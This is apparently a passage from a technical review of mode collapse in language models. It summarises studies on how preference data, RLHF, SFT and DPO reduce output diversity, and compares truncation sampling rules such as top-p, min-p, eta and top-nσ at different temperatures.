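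The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. When the likelihood gap between the answers was one standard deviation larger, the odds of the more typical answer winning were 42% to 47% higher. Across all 28,283 pairs, the estimates adjusted for differences in correctness were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

The researchers also examined 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models. The models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of bias because the pairs were not matched for correctness, so the preferred answers may have been more predictable because they were better. The preferences in one of the datasets came from GPT-4, not from people.

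The HelpSteer analysis adjusted only for correctness, which leaves other explanations open. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and these qualities could make an answer both more helpful and more predictable. Length could also matter, because longer answers tend to have a higher average likelihood per token and raters may prefer them.

The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because it uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the HelpSteer test used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a value of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 for the whole answer. If the rewards are on the same scale, the exponent at β = 0.1 is only about 1.03, compared with 6.7 when 0.57 is used directly. At β = 0.001 it is about 3.9. The test is therefore evidence of a preference for typical text, but the collapse this preference causes could range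 from negligible to severe.

### Collapse when training maximizes only expected reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse can occur without biased raters and even when the best answers have equal rewards. They analyze training that maximizes only the average reward, with no penalty. In their simplified model, each answer has its own score z, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and training continuously adjusts the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Each score then changes at this rate:

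dz(y)/dt = p(y) × ( R(y) − average reward )

The answer's own probability appears in the equation because the model learns from samples of its own output. The model samples a common answer more often than an equally good rare one, so the common answer's score rises faster, which makes it even more common.

Consider two good answers with a reward of 1, which start at 50% and 30%, and a bad answer with a reward of 0, which starts at 20%. The average reward is 0.8. The first answer's score initially rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Solving the equation for this example gives the following probabilities as the bad answer disappears:

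| Bad answer | First good answer | Second good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| 0.1% | 90.4% | 9.5% |

Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best distribution would instead keep the original 5 to 3 ratio, giving 62.5% to the first good answer and 37.5% to the second.

Sinha and colleagues say that collapse is inevitable and that the ratio between answers grows exponentially, which is more than their equation supports. If every possible answer has the same reward, none is above average and the scores don't change. In the example, the good answers are above average only because the bad answer still has some share. As that share shrinks, the difference between the good answers keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

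They also say their result holds with or without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, but adding either one changes the objective and therefore the distribution that maximizes it. Elsewhere they say, more accurately, that the KL penalty opposes collapse and needs careful tuning.

In one experiment, a program moved through a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one endpoint and 7 to the other. During GRPO training, the program reached both early on, but nearly all its attempts eventually ended at the one with more paths, despite an entropy bonus. If every path were equally likely, only 83% of attempts would end there. Language may have a similar structure, since a familiar idea that can be expressed in many different sentences has more ways to appear in a sample.

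This feedback is a plausible explanation for the extra collapse in the experiment with 1 and 2. Most of the KL penalties there were weak, so they would have done little to restore the original ratio after chance or an initial preference made one number more common. The equation simplifies language model training, though, because it gives every answer an independent score. In a real model, training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones.

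### Nonzero probability is not diversity

One objection is that a KL penalty makes it impossible for the trained model to collapse to a single answer or a small set of answers. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) make this argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They derive the same best distribution differently, by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1. They reason that because the exponential in this distribution is always positive, the trained model gives every answer some probability if the reference model does.

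The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be too small to matter. Suppose ten answers are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the rest. At β = 0.01, that answer's probability becomes 99.96%, and the effective number of answers is 1.0008. A user would have to ask about 2,450 times, on average, to see one of the other nine.

Even a model that nearly always names Valparaíso when asked for a random city would not have mode collapse by the standard in this proof. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that as the penalty approaches zero, the distribution concentrates on the answers with the highest reward.

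### What the derivations assume

The closed-form solution describes training that includes a KL penalty and reaches the optimum. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, not all reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers uses the penalty. Real training also stops after a limited number of steps. If it stops before the optimum, the model may keep more variety than the formula predicts, or it may have less, as in the experiment with 1 and 2.

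The formulas also assume one reward and one reference model, but developers often train in several stages. If they repeat a stage with the same reward, using the newly trained model as the reference, the exponential factor applies twice. This gives the same result as a single stage with half the original β, so a penalty that looks moderate at each stage can permit a large change overall.

The typicality formula also assumes that the same model is used to measure typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice, the reference is often a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The first factor would then be the fine-tuned model's probability, multiplied by the base model's probability raised to the power α/β. Any variety lost during fine-tuning would already be missing from the reference, and these equations don't explain that loss.

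These results all concern the probabilities of whole answers, not sentence rhythm. Typicality bias could make prose more uniform if predictable text also has more regular sentences, but the HelpSteer test measured only likelihood and helpfulness, not sentence length.

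## Measurements at each stage of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Researchers can give several checkpoints of one model the same prompts and see when variety disappears. This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of unrelated models, which can differ in size, design and source text as well as post-training. Two successive checkpoints differ only in the training between them, so that training must have caused any drop in variety beyond chance. Identifying which part of the training was responsible is harder, because each stage usually brings both a new method and new data.

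### The dispute over RLHF

An early forum post on mode collapse, written by Janus in 2022, blamed RLHF for the narrow answers of text-davinci-002. At the time, OpenAI had published little about how it trained the model. OpenAI later documented that it had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The narrow answers were therefore mainly evidence about supervised fine-tuning, although human ratings determined which model answers were used.

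In the early 2023 forum post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture compared text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI did train with RLHF, with text-davinci-002 and a base model. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is the Shannon index H applied to tokens. When asked for a random integer, the RLHF model did not settle on 97 as text-davinci-002 had. Across four prompts, entropy did not differ consistently between the base model and the tuned ones. However, two of the prompts imitated computer sessions that print a random number, so they are weak evidence about ordinary chat.

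The researchers also reused the 2022 post's story prompt about a lawyer representing an AI. Text-davinci-002 had repeatedly ended the story with the narrator leaving. An older base model, davinci, included a departure in six of ten attempts and got stuck repeating text in three others. But the researchers used a low temperature, 0.3, which makes any model's answers more alike.

Commenters objected that token entropy can fail to detect repetitiveness that readers notice. One cited an OpenAI model, trained to write positive text, that steered every story toward a wedding party. Such a model could have many plausible next words at each step and still end every story the same way. The researchers had also tried an embedding measure, but it gave large distances between similar answers. They added a note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did show lower entropy after RLHF.

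### Conflicting results about the stage responsible

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF. They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model picks one. They found that RLHF models handled unfamiliar kinds of prompts better than SFT models, but their output was less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts. Because the comparison was with SFT, it doesn't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

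*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tracked a series of models through a controlled version of the whole training process. It measured the spread of next-token predictions separately from the variety of finished answers, the distinction the forum commenters had raised. SFT and the reward-based step affected the two differently, so a stage that looks harmless by one measure may still reduce diversity by the other.

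Studies also disagree about which training stage reduces diversity most. Karouzos and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that O'Mahony and colleagues found the largest loss at the reward step in creative tasks, while Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found it during DPO in stories. For reasoning problems, they cite *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which found the main loss during SFT.

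Dang and colleagues tracked pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. During SFT, pass@1 improved while pass@k fell quickly, and reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. They attribute the fall to the model concentrating on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question. If that answer is wrong, further attempts mostly repeat the mistake.

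### Three training lines from one base model

In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues examined whether differences in training data could explain this disagreement. They used 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, whose developers released models from every stage along with the training data. All 13 have about 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model along three lines of training.

The Think line is trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data contain about 2.3 million examples written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line, which answers directly, starts SFT from the Think line's SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Both lines then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

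Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summaries, code, math, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed the Think models' written reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only final answers. The table shows changes in mean embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
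|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

After SFT, the Instruct line had 62% of the base model's variety, a 38-point loss. But it had started from a Think checkpoint with only 38%, so its own SFT increased variety. SFT reduced variety when the answers came from two teachers and increased it when they came from more sources, which is the study's best evidence that SFT data matter. By the end of training, though, the two lines had almost equal variety, so the broader data only delayed the loss.

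DPO removed more variety from Instruct than from Think. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had already collapsed and had little variety left to remove. But DPO also removed a larger share of the remaining variety from Instruct, about 37% compared with 11% from Think. On some tasks, DPO increased variety. On grade-school math problems, it raised Instruct's variety by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then cut it by 37 points.

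Most of the RL-Zero models improved very little, so their result is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it seems. On the same math problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Training that barely changes a model's behavior is unlikely to reduce its variety much. One exception was a model trained for longer on code, whose accuracy on the HumanEval coding test rose from 1.6% to 66.5% with no loss of overall variety, though the variety score includes wrong answers.

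None of these reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty, so the formula for the best distribution under that penalty doesn't predict their results.

### More varied words, more similar stories

The measures conflicted most on the story prompts. The finished Think model used far more varied word sequences than the base model, but its stories were much closer to one another in meaning, and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. A model judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, although such judges may favor conventional writing.

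The sampling temperature of 0.6 could have distorted this comparison, so the researchers sampled the base model again at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1.0 and a stricter top-p limit of 0.7 instead of 0.95.

| Measure on story prompts | Base model at 0.6 | Base model at 1.0 | Think model at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity (EAD) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

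The lower temperature exaggerated the rise in lexical diversity and slightly understated the fall in semantic diversity, but both changes remain large after correcting for it. Across all 15 tasks, the base model's embedding distance was 11% lower at a temperature of 0.6 than at 1.0, far too small a difference to explain the losses during training. The check is incomplete because the researchers did not resample the trained models, and the stricter top-p limit would have offset some of the effect of the higher temperature.

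Repetition may explain the base model's low lexical score, since base models often loop at low temperatures. If so, part of the rise came from less repetition rather than a richer vocabulary. The study didn't test this explanation, and none of its measures covers sentence length.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether written reasoning itself makes answers more alike. They made the Think models skip it by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, but on summaries of Reddit posts, the finished model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. A model judge preferred these summaries to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so the extra variety may have come largely from worse summaries. On most other tasks, skipping the reasoning made little difference to variety,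 which suggests that the narrowing was already in the model's learned distribution.

### Fewer errors or fewer alternatives

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the variety lost by giving fewer wrong answers from the variety lost among correct answers. The table shows the embedding distance among all answers and among correct answers, for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

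| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
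| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss of diversity came from correct answers becoming more alike. Karouzos and colleagues report similar shares for most tasks, including 57% to 64% for math. For MBPP they report 38%, which matches the share of the drop that came from removing errors, so they may have reversed the two shares. Correct MBPP programs also became more alike in structure, with the average distance between them falling from 0.93 to 0.69.

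The HumanEval result doesn't show that the loss of variety in code was mostly harmless, because the base model's score covers far fewer problems than the Instruct model's. The distance calculation requires at least two correct answers to a problem, and in 16 attempts the base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems even once. The problems that count toward its score are probably easy ones with similar solutions.

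Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They found that preference-tuned models had less variety overall, but more when they counted only outputs of sufficient quality. They attribute the increase to a larger number of good outputs rather than greater differences among them.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Karouzos and colleagues discard wrong answers and measure the distance between the rest, so producing more correct answers doesn't by itself raise the score. Another kind of measure can include every attempt and give credit to a pair only if both answers are good and they differ. That score can rise even when the good answers become more alike.

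On grade-school math, the base model got about 52% of all attempts right and the Instruct model 80%. If attempts succeed independently, two attempts are both correct 27% of the time for the base model and 64% for Instruct. Multiplying these rates by the distances between correct answers (0.135 for the base model and 0.074 for Instruct) gives rough combined scores of 0.037 and 0.047. Instruct scores higher because it is correct more often, even though its correct answers are closer together.

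Narrowing also reduces the benefit of asking a model several times. Majority voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, raised the base model's accuracy on these problems from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Think had less room to improve, but its attempts also varied less. On questions about popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

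Unlike Dang and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues did not find a general fall in pass@k. The base model solved 76% of the algebra problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the finished Think model solved 79%. A model can therefore give less varied answers and still find a correct one as often as before.

### Losing the ability to switch perspective

A model that gives one answer by default may still give another when a user asks for it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tested whether training can also weaken that ability in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026). They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each side of one of six cultural values, such as collectivism versus individualism.

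For each value, the study trained one copy of a model toward each side and tested checkpoints during training. It used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO only on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF only on Llama 3.1. It defines "default collapse" as answers concentrating on one side when the prompt favors neither, and "steerability" as the ability to follow an explicit instruction to answer from either side.

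Both problems appeared under all three methods. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral test questions early in the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more gradually, until the models often chose the trained side even when the prompt requested the other. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability further. Both problems also appeared on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and when models answered in their own words, though steerability declined later in training with this format.

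Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models were refusing the instruction or could no longer tell which answer matched it. They described one side's view and asked the model to identify the matching answer without adopting that view. Performance on this recognition task fell at about the same rate as steerability. Recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures.

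They next trained the final Llama checkpoints only on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of updates, and the models largely kept their trained defaults. The fast recovery suggests that the earlier training had made the other view hard to reach but had not erased it. This result doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording and the improvement may have carried over from one to the other.

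The researchers deliberately made the training one-sided and don't present it as representative of how companies train assistants, which usually combines many goals. Their main tests measured which of two positions a model chose, not how much its wording or ideas varied across repeated answers.

### Separating data from method

Dierking and colleagues show that one-sided data can narrow a model under SFT, DPO and RLHF. They can't rank the methods by how much damage each does, because they ran DPO and RLHF on different models and training strength has no common scale across methods.

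The Olmo 3 checkpoints have the opposite limitation, because they come from a realistic training process in which several things change at once. The Think and Instruct lines differ in their SFT data, in whether they write out reasoning and in the preference pairs used for DPO. Instruct also had an extra round of SFT, since it began from the Think checkpoint. Its recovery of variety could come from the broader data, from further training of a collapsed model or from both. The order of the stages matters too, because a later stage can't remove variety that is already gone. All 13 checkpoints are from one model family at one size, so other models may lose variety at different stages.

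A cleaner experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint and test each method with both a narrow and a broad set of answers. The data would be the main cause if the broad set preserved variety under every method, whereas a method that narrowed the model with both sets would itself be the main cause. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of the data mix to future work.

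## Tests of temperature and truncation rules

People who run a finished model can often change how the software samples tokens from its predictions, though they can't undo its training. Raising the temperature is the obvious way to get more varied answers, and truncation rules are meant to keep those answers readable. Tests mostly find that these settings control how quickly text becomes incoherent at high temperatures but do much less to reduce a model's preference for one answer.

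### Why truncation rules exist

Researchers introduced truncation rules to make text coherent, not to make answers varied. With early neural models, always choosing the most likely token produced generic, repetitive text, while sampling from the full distribution could produce nonsense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) described this problem and proposed top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens.

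*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* later offered an explanation for the nonsense. It treats a model's next-token distribution as a mixture:

p_model = λ × p_true + (1 − λ) × q

Here p_true is the real distribution of human text, q is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is near 1. Training would add q because the loss is very large when the next token in the training text has a predicted probability close to zero, and giving every token a little probability avoids this. The added probability is harmless when a model only scores text, but it becomes a problem when software samples from the model thousands of times. The mixture is an idealized assumption, since nobody can observe p_true.

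The paper derives two principles from this model. The first is that a truncation rule should keep any token with a substantial probability. The second is that when every token has a low probability, the rule should discard only those that are low compared with the rest. Top-p breaks the first principle. After the word "Donald" at the start of a document, GPT-2 large assigned "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with a limit of 0.95 discards all other continuations. The paper's own rule, eta sampling, keeps several of them. Human readers found long documents generated with eta sampling more plausible than those generated with earlier rules, and eta sampling was better at breaking out of repetition.

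### How the rules choose tokens

Each rule selects a set of allowed tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. The user chooses the values of k, P, ε and m, and H is the Shannon index of the next-token distribution.

| Rule | Tokens it keeps |
|---|---|
| Top-k | The k most likely tokens |
| Top-p | The smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least P |
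| Eta | Every token with p > min( ε, √ε × e^(−H) ) |
| Min-p | Every token with p ≥ m × the top token's probability |

Suppose two good tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.38, and 20,000 bad tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally. At a temperature of 1, a bad token appears 2% of the time. At 1.5, each bad token is still very unlikely, but their combined probability is 62%. The next table shows how many bad tokens each rule keeps when the software applies the temperature before truncating, and how often it then draws a bad token.

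| Rule | Bad tokens kept at 1 | Bad tokens kept at 1.5 | Chance of a bad token at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20,000 | 62% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48 | 48 | 0.4% |
| Top-p, P = 0.9 | 0 | 16,764 | 58% |
| Eta, ε = 0.0009 | 0 | 20,000 | 62% |
| Min-p, m = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Top-p fails because the two good tokens now hold only 38% of the probability, so the rule must include thousands of bad tokens to reach 90%. Eta fails because its threshold drops as the distribution flattens, from 0.0009 to 0.000026, which is just below the probability of each bad token. Min-p compares each token only with the most likely one, so the size of the tail doesn't affect it. Top-k does well here, but in a context with hundreds of good continuations it would discard all but 50.

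None of these rules changes the ratio between the probabilities of the tokens it keeps. At a temperature of 1, min-p gives the two good tokens probabilities of 61% and 39%, the same ratio as before truncation. A truncation rule can therefore add variety only indirectly, by making a higher temperature usable.

When one answer is already dominant, truncation can remove the alternatives. Min-p with threshold m and temperature T keeps a token only if its original probability is at least mᵀ times that of the top token. If three one-token answers have probabilities of 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, min-p with m = 0.1 discards the last two at temperatures of both 1 and 2. It keeps the second answer only above a temperature of about 2.2.

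### Why a higher temperature does not reverse training

Post-training can sharpen the distribution over whole answers, for example by raising each answer's probability to a power, as in the typicality model. The right temperature would cancel this sharpening if software could apply it to whole answers, because temperature also raises probabilities to a power. But software applies temperature to one token at a time, which does not have the same effect.

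In a small example, a reference model starts half its answers with token A and half with token B. Only one continuation can follow A, while five equally likely continuations can follow B. The A answer therefore has probability 0.5 and each B answer has probability 0.1. Training that squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1 gives the A answer 0.833 and each B answer 0.033.

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability, which would restore the original distribution if applied to the six complete answers. Applied token by token, it changes the first choice from 83% A and 17% B to 69% and 31%, instead of the original 50% each, and leaves the five continuations of B equally likely. Squaring favored A so strongly because the other half of the probability was divided among five answers, and that division can't be seen in the first token's probabilities. No finite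 temperature makes the first choice even again, and very high temperatures would also make bad tokens nearly as likely as good ones.

Temperature also adds much more variety to some models' outputs than to others'. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared word associations from three models with those from people. At a temperature of 2, the study's count of different responses averaged 33.8 for Mistral, 27.5 for Llama and only 2.6 for Qwen, compared with 38.4 for people. As temperature rose, the models' associations generally became less typical of human ones.

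Temperature may affect wording more than meaning. In a check of their sampling settings, Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's lexical diversity was 18% lower on average at the lower temperature, while embedding distance was 11% lower and logical variety was 3% lower. They didn't report how quality changed.

### Good tokens mixed with bad ones

Every rule in the table ranks tokens by probability and drops those below a cutoff. This works only if valid tokens rank above invalid ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested that assumption on 14 models in May 2026. They call a model order-calibrated if every valid token is at least as likely as every invalid one. They call it shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. For example, a shape-calibrated model asked for a random digit would give each digit a 10% probability.

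To decide which tokens were valid in open-ended tasks such as stories, the researchers took an unfinished answer, forced the model to continue with a particular token, and then let it complete the text by always picking the most likely next token. A model judge scored the result for grammar, meaning and overall quality, and the token counted as valid if the scores reached 9 out of 10. The judge agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 texts. Sampling ten completions per token instead gave nearly the same results.

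In one test, Qwen3.5-35B had started a story with "In". The token ranked 507th led to a sentence beginning "Inebriated by the scent of rain", which scored 10. The next-ranked token inserted Chinese characters into the sentence and scored 5. The token ranked 42,273rd produced a good opening, "In cartoons, the sky is always blue", but a cutoff low enough to include that token would also admit many bad ones. Across nine model sizes from three families, larger models separated valid from invalid tokens only slightly better.

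To measure how much variety rank-based rules lose, the researchers built an oracle that sampled only from tokens already labeled valid. The oracle controlled only the first two tokens, and generation then continued normally. For the ordinary rules, they tried a range of temperatures and settings and reported the highest diversity among those that kept at least 80% of outputs valid.

| Method | Mean embedding distance | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
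|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No truncation | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Top-k and min-p both gave somewhat more variety than sampling without truncation, at an acceptable level of quality. The results varied a lot, with a spread of about 0.11 to 0.15 around each average distance. The oracle needs to know which tokens are valid, so it can't be used in practice, but its result shows that the models could produce good openings that the ordinary rules missed.

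#### The two theorems

Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove that a rank-based cutoff that keeps validity high loses an exponentially growing share of the valid answers as the number of difficult steps increases. The theorem assumes that software samples evenly from the tokens it keeps. It defines a step as difficult if every cutoff that keeps the loss of precision there below some level η must lose a share of the valid continuations, measured by ρ. With m difficult steps and a chance of at least 1 − δ that the whole answer is valid, the share of valid answers still reachable is at most:

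exp( −ρ × ( m − ln(1/(1 − δ)) / η ) )

This bound applies when the expression in the outer parentheses is positive. Suppose a cutoff must exclude about 10% of valid continuations at each difficult step (ρ = 0.1) unless it lets in about 5% invalid tokens (η = 0.05). If 90% of answers have to be valid, the cutoff can let in that many invalid tokens at only about two steps. With 100 difficult steps, at most 0.006% of the valid answers remain reachable.

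This loss may be less serious in practice than it sounds. If each step had ten valid choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ valid answers, and 0.006% of them is still far more than anyone could read. The theorem covers only the share of answers lost, not whether the remaining ones are repetitive. It also assumes that difficult steps are common, but the researchers could measure this over only three consecutive tokens because the number of branches grows so quickly. The oracle's result is more direct evidence that the missing answers differ in meaning from the ones the models give.

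A second theorem covers temperature without truncation. It assumes that the model has perfect order calibration, that each token is less likely than the one ranked above it by a constant factor, that answers have a fixed length, and that the number of valid choices at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices. Suppose there are two valid tokens at each step and 99% of answers must be valid. The constant factor then has to be at least 10, which splits the valid probability 91% to 9%. Each step has effectively 1.36 options instead of 2, and after ten steps the effective number of valid answers is at most 2% of the total. The researchers acknowledge that real distributions have a heavier tail, so the theorem describes a mechanism and doesn't predict any particular model's diversity.

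How much a better cutoff could help depends on the task. When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a random US state, a cutoff based only on the number of valid tokens at each step achieved perfect validity and diversity. The model already ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but top-k, top-p and min-p didn't separate them at the right point. For random digits with a limit on their sum, the count-based cutoff didn't achieve both, because the models ranked some invalid tokens above valid ones.

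### The dispute over min-p

Min-p became popular in open-source software as a way to use high temperatures without losing coherence. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues claimed in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) that it improved both quality and diversity. In individual cases, the rule works as designed. When a model completed a sentence about a rainbow and the refraction of light, min-p at a temperature of 3 kept only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p also allowed "water" and "moisture".

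Much of the original evidence is about accuracy at high temperatures. On grade-school math at a temperature of 1.5, Mistral 7B answered 18.4% of questions correctly with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. But at a temperature of 0.7, the two rules scored 35.2% and 36.1%, about twice min-p's score at 1.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 26.3% with min-p at a temperature of 2 but fell to 6.5% with top-p. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Min-p probably preserved the model's ability to answer in the right format more than its knowledge of science.

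In the paper's most relevant test of variety, the researchers ran each rule at 20 settings on the same math problems and compared accuracy with the diversity of only the correct solutions, measured in an embedding space. Min-p reached better combinations of accuracy and diversity than top-p did, though only for one small model.

The human ratings caused most of the dispute. Participants read three stories by Llama 3 70B for each setting and rated their quality and diversity from 1 to 10. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 54 participants remained. The table shows quality, then diversity, for the settings meant to produce high diversity.

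| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96, 7.66 | 7.67, 7.04 | 8.02, 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85, 7.57 | 7.75, 7.66 | 7.98, 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83, 7.43 | 7.11, 7.49 | 7.57, 7.66 |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that the original min-p paper had left out the ratings for sampling without truncation, a third of the scores. It had also pooled every setting into one statistical test, including one where top-p used a limit of 0.1, which makes almost any model repetitive. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests on the high-diversity settings, and min-p was significantly better in five. After they corrected for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality at a temperature of 3, compared with no truncation, and in none of the tests of diversity.

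Min-p has the highest average in every row of the table, so the ratings don't rule out a benefit, but any benefit was too small for this study to establish. More raters would not have solved this, because all raters read the same three stories for each setting. The min-p paper notes that a diversity rating for one set of three stories is a single estimate for that setting.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a revised paper that includes the missing ratings and refers to a second human study, which used less extreme top-p settings and a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. They say the new study reinforced their findings. Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed its data and disagreed. They found that min-p did better than the other rules in some conditions, but that all the rules scored lower in those conditions than min-p did at lower temperatures. They also reported that one of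 min-p's scores in the new study should have been 5.80 instead of 7.80.

The two teams disagree partly about what counts as a fair comparison. Nguyen and colleagues compare rules at the same temperature, because many users pick a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best result each rule can reach after tuning all the settings. They tested nine models on grade-school math, in base and tuned versions, at 31 temperatures. With equal amounts of tuning, min-p matched the other rules or did slightly worse. After they corrected the prompt format, min-p did better for two of 12 models. The sweep measured only accuracy, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result on the diversity of correct solutions.

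*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) largely reconciles these results. The four truncation rules tested improved accuracy only where a high temperature had reduced it, and the gain was larger where the loss was larger. Lowering the temperature also recovered most of the loss. For accuracy, then, min-p mainly offsets the effect of a high temperature.

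The case for using min-p to increase variety across answers is weaker, because *Artificial Hivemind* tested it and found that answers stayed highly similar. That test didn't measure quality.

### Long texts at high temperature

In November 2026, three of the min-p researchers joined a much larger comparison of truncation rules. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models on long stories, programming, reasoning and other tasks. It found little difference between the rules at a temperature of 1 but very large differences at 2.

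The comparison includes two newer rules. P-less keeps tokens whose probability is at least the collision probability, Σ p². Top-nσ keeps tokens whose raw score, before the softmax, is within n standard deviations of the highest score. Temperature divides the scores and their standard deviation by the same number, so it doesn't change which tokens top-nσ keeps.

In one test, ten models had to write 16,000 tokens of fiction without stopping. A model judge rated passages from 1 to 10. A text counted as looping if it ended in a long stretch of mostly repeated passages.

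| Rule | Median tokens kept at 1 and 2 | Quality of opening at 1 and 2 | Texts that end in a loop at 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2, about 90,000 | 5.2, 1.0 | 95%, 0% |
| Top-k 50 | 51, 51 | 5.2, 2.0 | 56%, 0% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1, 14 | 5.2, 3.8 | 97%, 9% |
| P-less | 1, 21 | 4.8, 3.6 | 99%, 44% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1, 1 | 5.2, 5.1 | 100%, 71% |

At a temperature of 2, text sampled with top-p avoided loops only because it was nonsense from the first paragraph. Top-nσ preserved the quality of the openings, but most of its stories still ended in loops. Even at a temperature of 1, quality under every rule fell to about 2.5 by the end. Forcing a model to continue is an artificial test, but the quality results were similar when models could stop naturally. On a set of long writing prompts at a temperature of 2, 93% of texts sampled with top-nσ stayed coherent and free of loops, compared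 with 69% for min-p and 1% for top-p.

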